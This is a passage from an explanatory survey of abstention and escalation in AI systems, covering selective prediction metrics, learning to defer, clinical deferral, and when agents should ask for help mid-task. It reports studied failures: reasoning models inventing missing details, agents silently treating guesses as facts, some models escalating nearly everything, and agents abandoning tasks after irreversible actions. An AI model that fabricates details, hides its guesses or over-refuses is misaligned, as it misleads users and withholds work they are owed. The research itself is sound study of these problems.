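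Luo and colleagues compared their reward with two others. One gives a point for each right answer and ignores confidence, and the other also subtracts the Brier score to improve calibration. The table shows their main results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with one or both of the key paragraphs removed from two thirds of the questions. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

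| Reward | AURC, similar questions | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Calibration error | AURC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Rank-weighted | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The rank-weighted reward gave the best ranking, although the model trained for calibration was much better calibrated. This supports the argument that models should be trained for ranking if the goal is to abstain well. Training only for correctness made the ranking on other tasks worse than no training.

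Other checks suggest a smaller advantage. When answers were generated with some randomness, the AURC on similar questions, averaged over five runs, was 0.478 with the rank-weighted reward and 0.509 with the calibration reward, less than half the difference in the table. A language model grades the answers for four of the other tasks, and with a different grader the difference in AURC shrank from 0.04 to 0.01. The method was also sensitive to its settings. With 32 questions per step instead of 48, the AURC on two unfamiliar sets of maths problems rose from 0.30 to 0.49, worse than with either of the other rewards.

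The medical exam results show that the method is far from practical use. Luo and colleagues set thresholds for 75% accuracy on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The rank-weighted model answered 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). The model trained for calibration answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). Both models would leave nearly the entire exam to someone else, and they answered too few questions to tell the methods apart.

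### "I may be wrong" and "this question has no answer"

All of these scores estimate whether an answer is right, but some questions have no right answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The owner doesn't mention the dog's weight, so no dose can be correct. The chance of a right answer is really a product of two probabilities:

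Pr(right) = Pr(the question has an answer) · Pr(right, if it has one)

A hard calculation that has a definite answer, and that the model would get right half the time, has a confidence score of 0.5, and so does an easy question with a 50% chance of missing a necessary detail. A single threshold treats them the same, but they call for different responses. A stronger model or an expert could do the calculation, but neither could work out a missing detail, such as a dog's weight, without asking.

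Confidence signals can also miss the problem. If the model assumes a 20 kg dog every time, it will answer 100 mg every time. The arithmetic is easy, so the token probabilities will be high, and the samples will all agree.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, covering six situations:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
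- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- It is unclear what the user is asking for.

They counted any response that avoids a definite answer as an abstention, including a request for more information. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. They also checked that models rarely abstained on answerable questions, since a model that never answers would have perfect recall. Another language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between models may be due to judging errors.

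Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. It was hardly any higher for larger models. For example, the versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention recall was 24% lower on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and some gave a definite final answer even after expressing doubt in their intermediate steps. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made them less likely to abstain when they should.

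Training may explain part of this. Developers often train reasoning models only on problems with checkable answers and reward each correct answer, so the models get no practice in recognising problems that have no answer. In a series of models released after each stage of training, the stage that used such rewards reduced recall. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

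*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer it anyway. If so, developers may be able to build a separate answerability score from it, with its own threshold. Setting this threshold requires labelled examples of unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made some by deleting the context from ordinary maths and science problems, but this produces only questions with missing details, so a threshold based on them may not work for questions with a false premise or an outdated answer.

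## Escalation: abstaining when a person takes the case

Abstention becomes escalation when the withheld case goes to a person, who decides it. Coverage and selective risk don't measure how well that person does. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of a self-driving car, both numbers are the same whether the driver who has to take over is awake or asleep.

### System risk

System risk is the error rate over all cases, whoever decides them:

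system risk = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × the person's error rate on escalated cases

Suppose a model answers 70% of cases, gets 8% of those wrong, and hands the rest to a person. The model's mistakes make up 5.6% of all cases. If the person errs on 5% of the cases they receive, that adds 1.5 percentage points, for a system risk of 7.1%. With the same model but a person who errs on 25% of those cases, the person's mistakes add 7.5 points, for a system risk of 13.1%.

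Whether escalation helps also depends on how the model would have done on the cases it escalated. If it would have got 20% of them wrong, answering everything would give a system risk of 11.6%. Escalating to the more accurate person would avoid over a third of those errors, while escalating to the less accurate one would add errors and take up that person's time.

A guarantee on selective risk therefore does not cover the risk of the whole system. In the ImageNet result described earlier, the network answered 59.4% of the test photographs with an error rate of 1.89%, within its 2% target. If a person labelled the rest and got 5% of them wrong, the system risk would be about 3.2%.

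The person's error rate in the formula has to be measured on escalated cases. Cases that confuse a model often confuse people too, so a person's error rate across all cases tends to understate their error rate on escalated ones. Chatrath and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents, treating reliability as a property of the agent and its reviewers together.

### Which cases to escalate

Withholding the least confident answers makes sense if abstaining is equally undesirable in every case. It can be a bad policy when a person takes over, because people find some cases much easier than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so it learns to pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer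 even when its confidence is low. It should also pass on more of the cases that the doctor knows well.

Suppose a clinic has two such cases and the doctor has time for one:

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Doctor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion without pigment | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Pigmented lesion | 80% | 98% | +18 points |

The model's confidence is lower for the lesion without pigment, so a 70% threshold would escalate that one to the doctor. The expected number of errors is then 0.45 from the doctor plus 0.20 from the model, or 0.65 in total. Escalating the pigmented lesion instead gives 0.02 from the doctor plus 0.40 from the model, or 0.42. If the model answered both, the total would be 0.60, so escalating the lower-confidence case is worse than not escalating.

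Madras and colleagues use the term "learning to defer" for training a model to take the person's accuracy into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that system risk is lowest when the model defers every case x for which

maxᵧ Pr(Y = y | x) ≤ Pr(M = Y | x)

Here M is the expert's decision. The left side is the chance that the best possible classifier is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right. If escalating also adds a loss equal to a fraction c of the loss from an error, the expert's chance of being right must exceed the classifier's by more than c. With c = 0.1, the doctor should still see the pigmented lesion.

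Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is equally accurate on every case. The person's advantage then depends only on the model's confidence, so both rules escalate the same cases. Madras and colleagues prove the equivalent result for training, that a fixed penalty for rejecting a case gives the same objective as learning to defer to someone whose loss is the same on every case.

### Training a model around an expert

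The system has to estimate these two probabilities from past cases that record both the true label and the expert's decision. A simple method trains one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then gives each case to whichever of the first model and the expert is predicted more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag show that this works in principle, but that it can waste the first model's capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway.

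In one example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The classifier can only separate labels with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups, so a classifier trained on all the data fits neither well. A classifier trained together with the deferral rule can ignore the expert's group and fit the other. Over 200 random variations of this set-up, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training.

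For neural networks, Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to the usual outputs for the labels. They apply the softmax function to all of them. For a training case with true label y, the loss is

L = −log pᵧ − [expert right] · log p(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right about that case and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the network can reduce its loss only by learning the label. When the expert was right, it can also reduce the loss by raising the "defer" output. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the outputs approach

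- Pr(Y = y | x) / (1 + q) for each label y
- q / (1 + q) for "defer"

where q is the expert's chance of being right. The divisor is the same throughout, so taking the largest output applies the optimal rule. For the pigmented lesion in the example, the largest label output would be 0.40 and "defer" would be 0.49, so the doctor gets the case. For the lesion without pigment, the values would be 0.39 and 0.35, and the model answers.

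They tested this with CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty people's labels for each test image in CIFAR-10. They drew a label at random for each image to simulate an average person, who was right 95.2% of the time. The last column below follows approximately from the published averages:

| Who decides | Share the model answers | Model's error rate | System risk | Person's error rate on escalated images |
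|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0% | – | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Separately trained confidence scores | 79.5% | 3.9% | 4.9% | about 9% |
| Network with a "defer" output | 51.7% | 0.8% | 3.7% | about 7% |

People made clearly more mistakes on the escalated images than on images in general. In the system with separate scores, their error rate was almost twice the average of 4.8%. A forecast using that average would have put that system's risk at about 4.1% instead of 4.9%.

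The network with a "defer" output made the fewest errors, but it also sent the person more than twice as many images (48% of them instead of 21%). For every 100 images, the person labels about 28 more to avoid 1.2 errors, or 23 extra images per error avoided. This is worthwhile only if labelling an image costs less than about 4% as much as an error. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can include a labelling cost, but this experiment didn't.

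Joint training helps most when data are scarce. One test used 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who identified five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed among all ten for images from the other five. The system was right 70.1% of the time with joint training and 62.3% with separate scores.

The experiments by Madras and colleagues also used simulated people. They took real records of criminal defendants and health insurance patients, and trained a second network, which had some information the model lacked, to act as the decision-maker. To make this decision-maker unreliable for one group, they reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients. The deferring models sent it more cases from the group it judged reliably and fewer from the other. They were also more accurate than ordinary rejection models at every rate of deferral. The best combination of model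 and decision-maker did better than either alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate than the model.

This shows that a model can learn a person's weaknesses when those weaknesses follow a simple pattern, but real ones may be harder to learn. The simulated decision-maker also had an unusual advantage in predicting which defendants would reoffend, because its extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals part of the answer.

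Mozannar and Sontag found a problem with the training loss in *Predict Responsibly* as well. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained with a version of this loss learned never to defer. It fit its training images almost perfectly, so it looked better than any expert during training, although it still made mistakes on new images.

A fair expert doesn't necessarily make the system fair, because the expert can't correct false alarms in cases the classifier never passes on. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When separate confidence scores decided which tweets the expert saw, the gap for the whole system was 0.45.

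### CoDoC

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system usually can't retrain it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, therefore leave the diagnostic model unchanged and add a small second model, called CoDoC, that decides whether to use its answer or ask a clinician. CoDoC learns from three pieces of information about each past case:

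- the diagnostic model's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease)
- the clinician's opinion
- whether the patient had the disease, according to a biopsy or another test

For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinician are right about patients with and without the disease. It combines these estimates into an "advantage function", weighted by how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm, and uses the model wherever the model has the advantage. Typically, CoDoC uses the model for very low and very high scores and sends cases with scores in a middle band to the clinician (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

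The limits of this band are hard to set because cancer is rare in screening. Among the 12,169 British mammograms the team used to fit CoDoC, only 243 showed cancer, and many bands can perform equally well on so few positive cases. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so a few unusual cases don't determine the band's limits.

The team tested CoDoC on past mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. In Britain, two radiologists read each examination, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared.

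| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Usual double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with the first radiologist, set to avoid false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

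The sensitivities look low partly because the team counted any cancer confirmed within 39 months of the scan, including some that may not have been visible at the time.

When radiologists double-read the escalated cases, CoDoC did better than the model. It also did better than the radiologists on one of the two measures and was not significantly worse on the other. It reduced the radiologists' work by 1.4 readings per woman, or about two thirds. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading alone. The specificities in the table imply a somewhat smaller reduction of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

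Escalating to a single radiologist saves far more work, needing only 15 readings per 100 women. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this as more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, which means it misses about 13 more of the 414 cancers in the test. Their criterion for "no worse" allowed a difference of up to 5 points, which is a lot in cancer screening.

They also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. For the other two, they showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have improved results significantly. Such a rule sends two X-rays with the same score to the same decision-maker, even if the clinician would be right about one and wrong about the other. Madras and colleagues ran into the same limit with their unreliable decision-maker,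 who was worse with one group of people. Thresholds on the model's score couldn't adapt to that, so they trained a network that also used the rest of the input.

All the clinicians' opinions in these tests came from old records. The radiologists had read the mammograms as part of their normal work, without knowing that a model had abstained on some of them. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research purely theoretical and write that hospitals and manufacturers still need to understand how clinicians interact with AI.

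### How escalation changes the person's judgement

Bondi, Koster and colleagues, including Dvijotham and Cemgil, had already run an experiment on this question. Their 2021 paper, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a model that sorts photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti by whether they show an animal. Judged against the consensus of several volunteers, the model was right on 97.2% of the images used to design the system, and an individual volunteer was right on 96.1%. Choosing perfectly between the two would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. Both were wrong on the remaining 0.6%, more than five times the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

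The team set the system to escalate about 1% of images, so people would review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000 (the first two figures are inferred from published averages). They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 escalated images, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Each person saw 20 images with each of four messages, and the team told nobody that all 80 had been escalated.

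| Message shown with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that knowing about the deferral made people expect a difficult image and look more carefully, but they didn't measure how long anyone took.

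Correct predictions raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. On the images the model got wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of images on which the model fails. Without seeing its prediction, people were right about 66.3% of the images the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Correct predictions therefore often matched what people already thought, while wrong ones came when people were close to guessing. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were less sure of their own answer.

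This is a problem for a system that escalates its least certain cases, because those are the cases where its prediction is most likely to be wrong and the person is most likely to be swayed by it.

The results also show that old records can mislead. A designer who assumed that people would be right 96% of the time would have been far off for these images. The balanced selection of images explains only a little of the difference, and replacing experienced volunteers with paid participants may explain part of it. The model was right about 57.7% of all the images that the system escalated. With the same mix of images and without seeing the model's predictions, the participants would have been right about 60% of the time, so escalating to them would hardly have improved accuracy.

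Raising people's accuracy by 3.5 points on the 1% of images that are escalated lowers system risk by only 0.035 points. In the earlier example, where the model escalates 30% of cases, the same improvement would lower it by about one point.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect the specific results to hold for other data or for experts. When two specialists on the Serengeti images took the same test, knowing that the model had deferred helped both, but the other effects differed somewhat. A safer conclusion is that the person's error rate should be measured on people who receive escalated cases in the same form as in real use.

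### Language models that choose when to escalate

A selective classifier's designer sets its threshold. A language model working as an agent often has to decide for itself whether to act or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measure how models make this choice. Let c_ℓ be the cost of a person's labour on an escalated case and c_w the cost of acting on a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right should escalate when

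p < 1 − c_ℓ / c_w

When a person takes the cases a model declines, Chow's rule applies with the cost of that person's labour as the cost of abstaining. If an error costs four times as much as the labour, the model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points would in effect use a threshold of 65% and act too often.

The study tested eight models on recorded decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, offensive comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction and, in a second step, chose whether to implement it or escalate. To separate this choice from the model's estimate of its own accuracy, the prompt included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91% of applications with a credit score above 700 were approved.

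All eight models escalated less when the signal indicated higher accuracy, but they differed greatly in how much accuracy they required. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column shows the ratio of error cost to labour cost for which that threshold would be right.

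| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. The line is a rough summary, since some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose. None of the eight models is a current frontier model, so the exact numbers matter less than the spread between models.

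The prompts in this test didn't mention any costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano and kept its prompts would probably send far more cases to its staff. Neither size nor model family predicts how cautious a model will be, because the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

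The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal and inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated. In 201 of 304 comparisons, the estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy. GPT-5-mini's estimates ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high depending on the kind of case, although its average estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%.

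### Teaching a model the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to make two of the models follow the 75% threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. Every prompt included the accuracy signal. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
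|---|---|---|
| No additions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low scores in the first row are unsurprising, since the models weren't given the cost ratio used to score them. Giving the Qwen model the ratio barely improved its choices until it also had time to reason. Even with both, it chose wrong about one time in five. The tests with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

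Fine-tuning worked much better. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on written-out calculations of the expected cost of acting, using the accuracy from the signal. For example, with an accuracy of 70% and a cost ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 30% = 1.2 times the cost of the labour, so the model should escalate. The trained model made the right choice in almost 100% of cases, including those about films, which it hadn't seen in training.

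This is mainly a test of arithmetic, because the signal supplies the model's accuracy, which is the hard number to get. Without the signal, the model invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from there. Its choices were then right about 84% of the time, but that average covers cost ratios from 2 to 50, and the extremes raise it. At ratios of 2 and 50, the thresholds are 50% and 98%, so almost any plausible guess about accuracy leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training can teach a model to apply a threshold, but someone still has to supply a reliable estimate of how often the model is right.

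### When the person can be wrong

In their calculation, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count labour as the only cost of escalation and treat the person's answer as correct by definition. The second assumption is reasonable for films if the case goes back to the user whose preference the model was trying to guess. It is less reasonable for offensive comments, because crowd-workers supplied the correct labels and a single moderator may disagree with them. It makes little sense for hotel bookings, because the right answer is whether the guest later cancelled, which the hotel manager can't know either.

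It is easy to drop the assumption. If the person is right with probability q, escalating costs c_ℓ for the labour plus an average of (1 − q) · c_w for the person's mistakes. The model should then escalate when

p < q − c_ℓ / c_w

With a cost ratio of 4, the threshold changes as follows:

| Person's accuracy on escalated cases | Escalate when the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
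| 91% | 66% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 35% |

The second row corresponds to the simulated person in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with separate confidence scores, and the last row to the estimate for Bondi and colleagues' participants. With only two answers to choose from, a well-calibrated model is always at least 50% sure, so it should never escalate to anyone in the last two rows. A model trained on the 75% rule would still escalate cases to them, which would increase both labour and errors whenever the model was more likely than the person to be right.

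A single value of q is still a simplification, since people are better at some cases than others. Letting q vary by case leads back to learning to defer, which requires a record of the person's decisions on cases where the correct answer later became known. Such records exist for loan officers and radiologists, but there may be none for an employee who approves an agent's requests, because the employee may never find out which approvals were mistakes.

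The labour cost c_ℓ also rests on the assumption that the person can start deciding at once. A photograph or a short loan application needs little introduction, although Bondi and colleagues found that even a few words beside a photograph affected people's accuracy. A driver who has to take over a moving car must first work out what is happening on the road. If understanding a case takes as long as deciding it, the labour cost doubles. With an error cost of four times the original labour cost, the threshold for escalating to a perfect decision-maker then falls from 75% to 50%. At that threshold, an agent choosing between two options would have no reason to ask.

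## Abstaining in the middle of a multi-step task

Four assumptions of selective classification fail for an agent partway through a task: that the model sees its whole input before deciding, that it decides only once, that cases are independent, and that withholding an answer changes nothing.

An agent receives its input over several steps. The travel agent from the earlier example has to search before it can determine whether the next departure has a free window seat. Liu and colleagues therefore separate reasons to abstain that are visible in the request or the list of tools from reasons that appear only once the agent uses the tools. A confidence score computed at the start can reflect a missing travel date, but not a fare rule that forbids changes, which the agent discovers later.

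Before each tool call, an agent can continue, check something, ask a question or stop. If it continues with a harmless search, it can still stop later and will have more information by then. A threshold designed for a single decision doesn't account for the value of waiting.

Each step of a run uses the results of earlier ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that an agent that fills a gap with a guess usually leaves no record of having guessed. The agent then treats the guess as a fact in later steps.

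Finally, stopping before the first commit action mostly wastes time and computing. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which lets a model submit or withhold its answer after one long chain of reasoning, accounts for the computing used to generate withheld answers. Stopping after a commit action can leave the user worse off than if the agent had never started.

### What coverage counts

For an agent, coverage could mean the share of steps it takes without help, the share of commit actions it carries out, or the share of tasks it finishes alone. These shares can differ widely.

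Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an error. Then 60.5% of tasks (0.99⁵⁰) are free of errors. Now suppose a monitor checks every step and wrongly stops 2% of the correct ones, again independently. It will interrupt about 64% of error-free tasks (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Coverage is 98% when measured over correct steps, but only 22% of all tasks finish with neither an error nor a false alarm. To interrupt at most 5% of error-free tasks, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

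Checking less often also reduces interruptions. The table assumes that three of the 50 steps are commit actions and that each check has the same 2% false alarm rate.

| When the monitor checks | Checks per task | Correct steps that pass a check | Error-free tasks without an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 50 | 98% | 36% |
| Before each commit action | 3 | 98% | 94% |
| Once, before the first step | 1 | 98% | 98% |

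An agent that checks only before commit actions may work for a long time on a false assumption. The check must also compare the action with the original request. A check that only compares a payment with the booking on the screen will miss a date that the agent misread at the first step.

The right unit depends on how the number will be used. Someone planning staff time needs the share of tasks that require help and the number of interruptions. If the monitor in the example checked every step of a thousand error-free tasks a day, and the agent resumed after each false alarm, there would be about a thousand false alarms a day, spread over 636 tasks. Someone worried about harm needs the error rate among the commit actions that the agent carries out.

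A risk-coverage curve is also harder to draw for an agent than for a classifier. With a classifier, one can apply any threshold to stored scores. Changing an agent's threshold changes what happens next in the task, so one can't always tell from old runs what the agent would have done.

### Before and after a commit action

Two agents that are equally likely to fail can need different treatment if one's mistakes are harder to undo. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be.

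The same applies to one agent at different times. Suppose ending up without a flight is a loss of 100 for the user (in any unit), and keeping the old flight is a loss of 10 because the user wanted a different one. Restoring a cancelled booking adds 5 to the loss. Let p be the chance that the agent completes the rebooking if it continues, and assume that a failed attempt leaves the user without a flight.

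| When the agent considers stopping | Cost of stopping | Expected cost of continuing | Stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cancelling | 10 | 100 · (1 − p) | 90% |
| After cancelling, while the airline will still restore the booking | 15 | 100 · (1 − p) | 85% |
| After the cancellation has become final | 100 | 100 · (1 − p) | never |

If p is 50%, the agent should stop before it cancels, or restore the booking while it still can. Once the cancellation is final, it should keep looking for a seat, because stopping guarantees the worst outcome. A fixed 90% confidence threshold would make the agent give up at that point.

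The last row assumes that further attempts can't make things worse. That assumption fails if the agent might buy a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, so stopping may again be right. The row also leaves out the option of passing the task to a person, who might find a seat that the agent can't.

Lin and colleagues express this comparison as an "intervention advantage":

A = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h]

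Here h is everything that has happened in the run so far, and U is the value of the outcome minus costs. Intervening could mean pausing, undoing an action, asking a person or ending the task. It is worthwhile if A is positive. A threshold on the risk of failure is enough only if a higher risk always makes intervening more valuable, as in Chow's rule. Estimating A is harder than estimating the chance of success, because it requires predicting what would happen both with and without the intervention.

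Liu and colleagues use the term "post-hoc abstention" for an agent that carries out an irreversible action and then refuses to go on. They count this as a failure, even if the final message correctly explains why the task was impossible. They also fail an agent that stops halfway without telling the user.

An agent can pause without giving up the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause that blocks only the next tool call, followed by one of three responses. If the call lacks required information, the agent asks for it. If the agent can't confirm something it relies on, it runs one limited check. If the action needs explicit approval, the agent states the consequences and asks for permission. If a check fails, the agent hands over the task instead of guessing.

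An agent's reasons for pausing can come from the tool it is calling rather than from the model's general confidence. For example, a payroll tool may require an employee number, an amount and a reason. A request to give Sarah a bonus supplies none of these, and the company may have several Sarahs. Lack of permission is a separate reason to pause, since an agent may be 99% sure that a payment is correct and still not be authorised to make it.

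### Escalation as optimal stopping

Even before taking any commit action, an agent has to choose between asking for help now and gathering more evidence. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) treats this choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone watches information arrive and chooses when to act. Shaikh studies a small language model that can pass a question to a stronger model before finishing its own answer.

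After each step, the system updates a belief, the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right. It uses signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Suppose the belief is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones doubles the odds to 3 to 1 and raises the belief to 75%. A second such signal raises it to about 86%. The system learns the weight of each signal from past runs with known outcomes. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the signals are independent within successful runs and within failed ones. Shaikh acknowledges that this assumption is false for real text.

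The cost of each option depends on the following quantities:

- q is the stronger model's chance of being right.
- L is the cost of a wrong final answer.
- γ is the one-off cost of escalating, including the delay.
- κ is the cost of one more step by the small model.
- T is the total number of steps, and t is the number taken so far.

Escalating now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. Finishing without help costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

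B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The last term accounts for the penalty a model incurs for its remaining steps if it finishes alone. At the final step this term is zero, which leaves the rule derived earlier for escalating to a fallible person. With q = 0.90, L = 1, γ = 0.15, κ = 0.002 and T = 40, the threshold is 82.8% after the first step and 75% after the last.

But this formula only compares escalating now with never escalating. The system can also let the small model take one more step and then decide whether to escalate. In the example with a 60% belief, a good signal would raise the belief to 75%, and an equally strong bad one would lower it to 43%. The average would still be 60%, but the system could continue after the good signal and escalate after the bad one. Shaikh calculates the value of this extra information by working backwards from the last step.

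The table shows the results of a simulation with the costs above, in which the small model succeeds 60% of the time. The computing cost includes the cost of escalation.

| Policy | Questions escalated | Right answers | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Always escalate at once | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Use the formula at every step | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
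| Include the value of waiting | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The formula escalated 62% of questions after one token because its first threshold is far above the starting belief. The policy that includes the value of waiting used thresholds between 2% and 8% until the last step, where the threshold jumped to 75%. Its early thresholds are low because another step costs only 0.002. If a step costs ten times as much, the best threshold is close to 100% for the first 20 steps, because even after those steps the remaining 20 would cost 0.40, while escalating has an expected cost of 0.25.

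All of this depends on the belief being accurate. Shaikh proves that, at the formula's threshold, using an estimated belief B̂ instead of the true one adds an expected cost of at most

L · E[|B − B̂|]

If the estimates are off by five percentage points on average, the added loss is at most 5% of the loss from a wrong answer. Calibration alone doesn't make estimates this accurate, because even a constant score can be calibrated.

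Confident mistakes are especially damaging. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing runs in a simulation look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also escalated fewer questions, 37% instead of 47%.

Shaikh concludes that improving the belief matters more than improving the decision rule, but the simulation doesn't fully support this. With exact beliefs, and counting each wrong answer as a loss of 1, the total loss was 0.195 with the formula and 0.151 with the policy that includes the value of waiting. By the bound above, beliefs would have to be off by at least four points on average to add as much loss as the difference between these totals.

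Shaikh's only test with real models used 257 short programming tasks and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 50%, the system escalated 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the smaller model's answer. The system solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated slightly fewer tokens than the smaller model alone. Waiting for each answer to finish before deciding took about 40% more tokens for the same accuracy. However, the comparison counts tokens from the two models equally, and the test didn't use the policy that includes the value of waiting.

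More importantly for agents, the larger model started every task from scratch, so the test didn't measure whether it could continue unfinished work. Shaikh's formula assumes that the larger model's success rate, q, is the same for every question and at every step. In the test, however, the larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed (56%), compared with 81% of all tasks.

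When an agent's actions change things, q can also fall during the task. Suppose a person who takes over before the cancellation has a 95% chance of completing the rebooking, but only a 50% chance afterwards because the seats are selling out. With γ/L = 0.15 and ignoring the cost of further steps, the threshold for escalating falls from 80% to 35%. It falls because the best time to ask has passed, not because the agent has become more trustworthy. Waiting for more evidence makes sense while the agent is searching for flights, but the next step may be a cancellation, which can do far more harm than using a few extra tokens.

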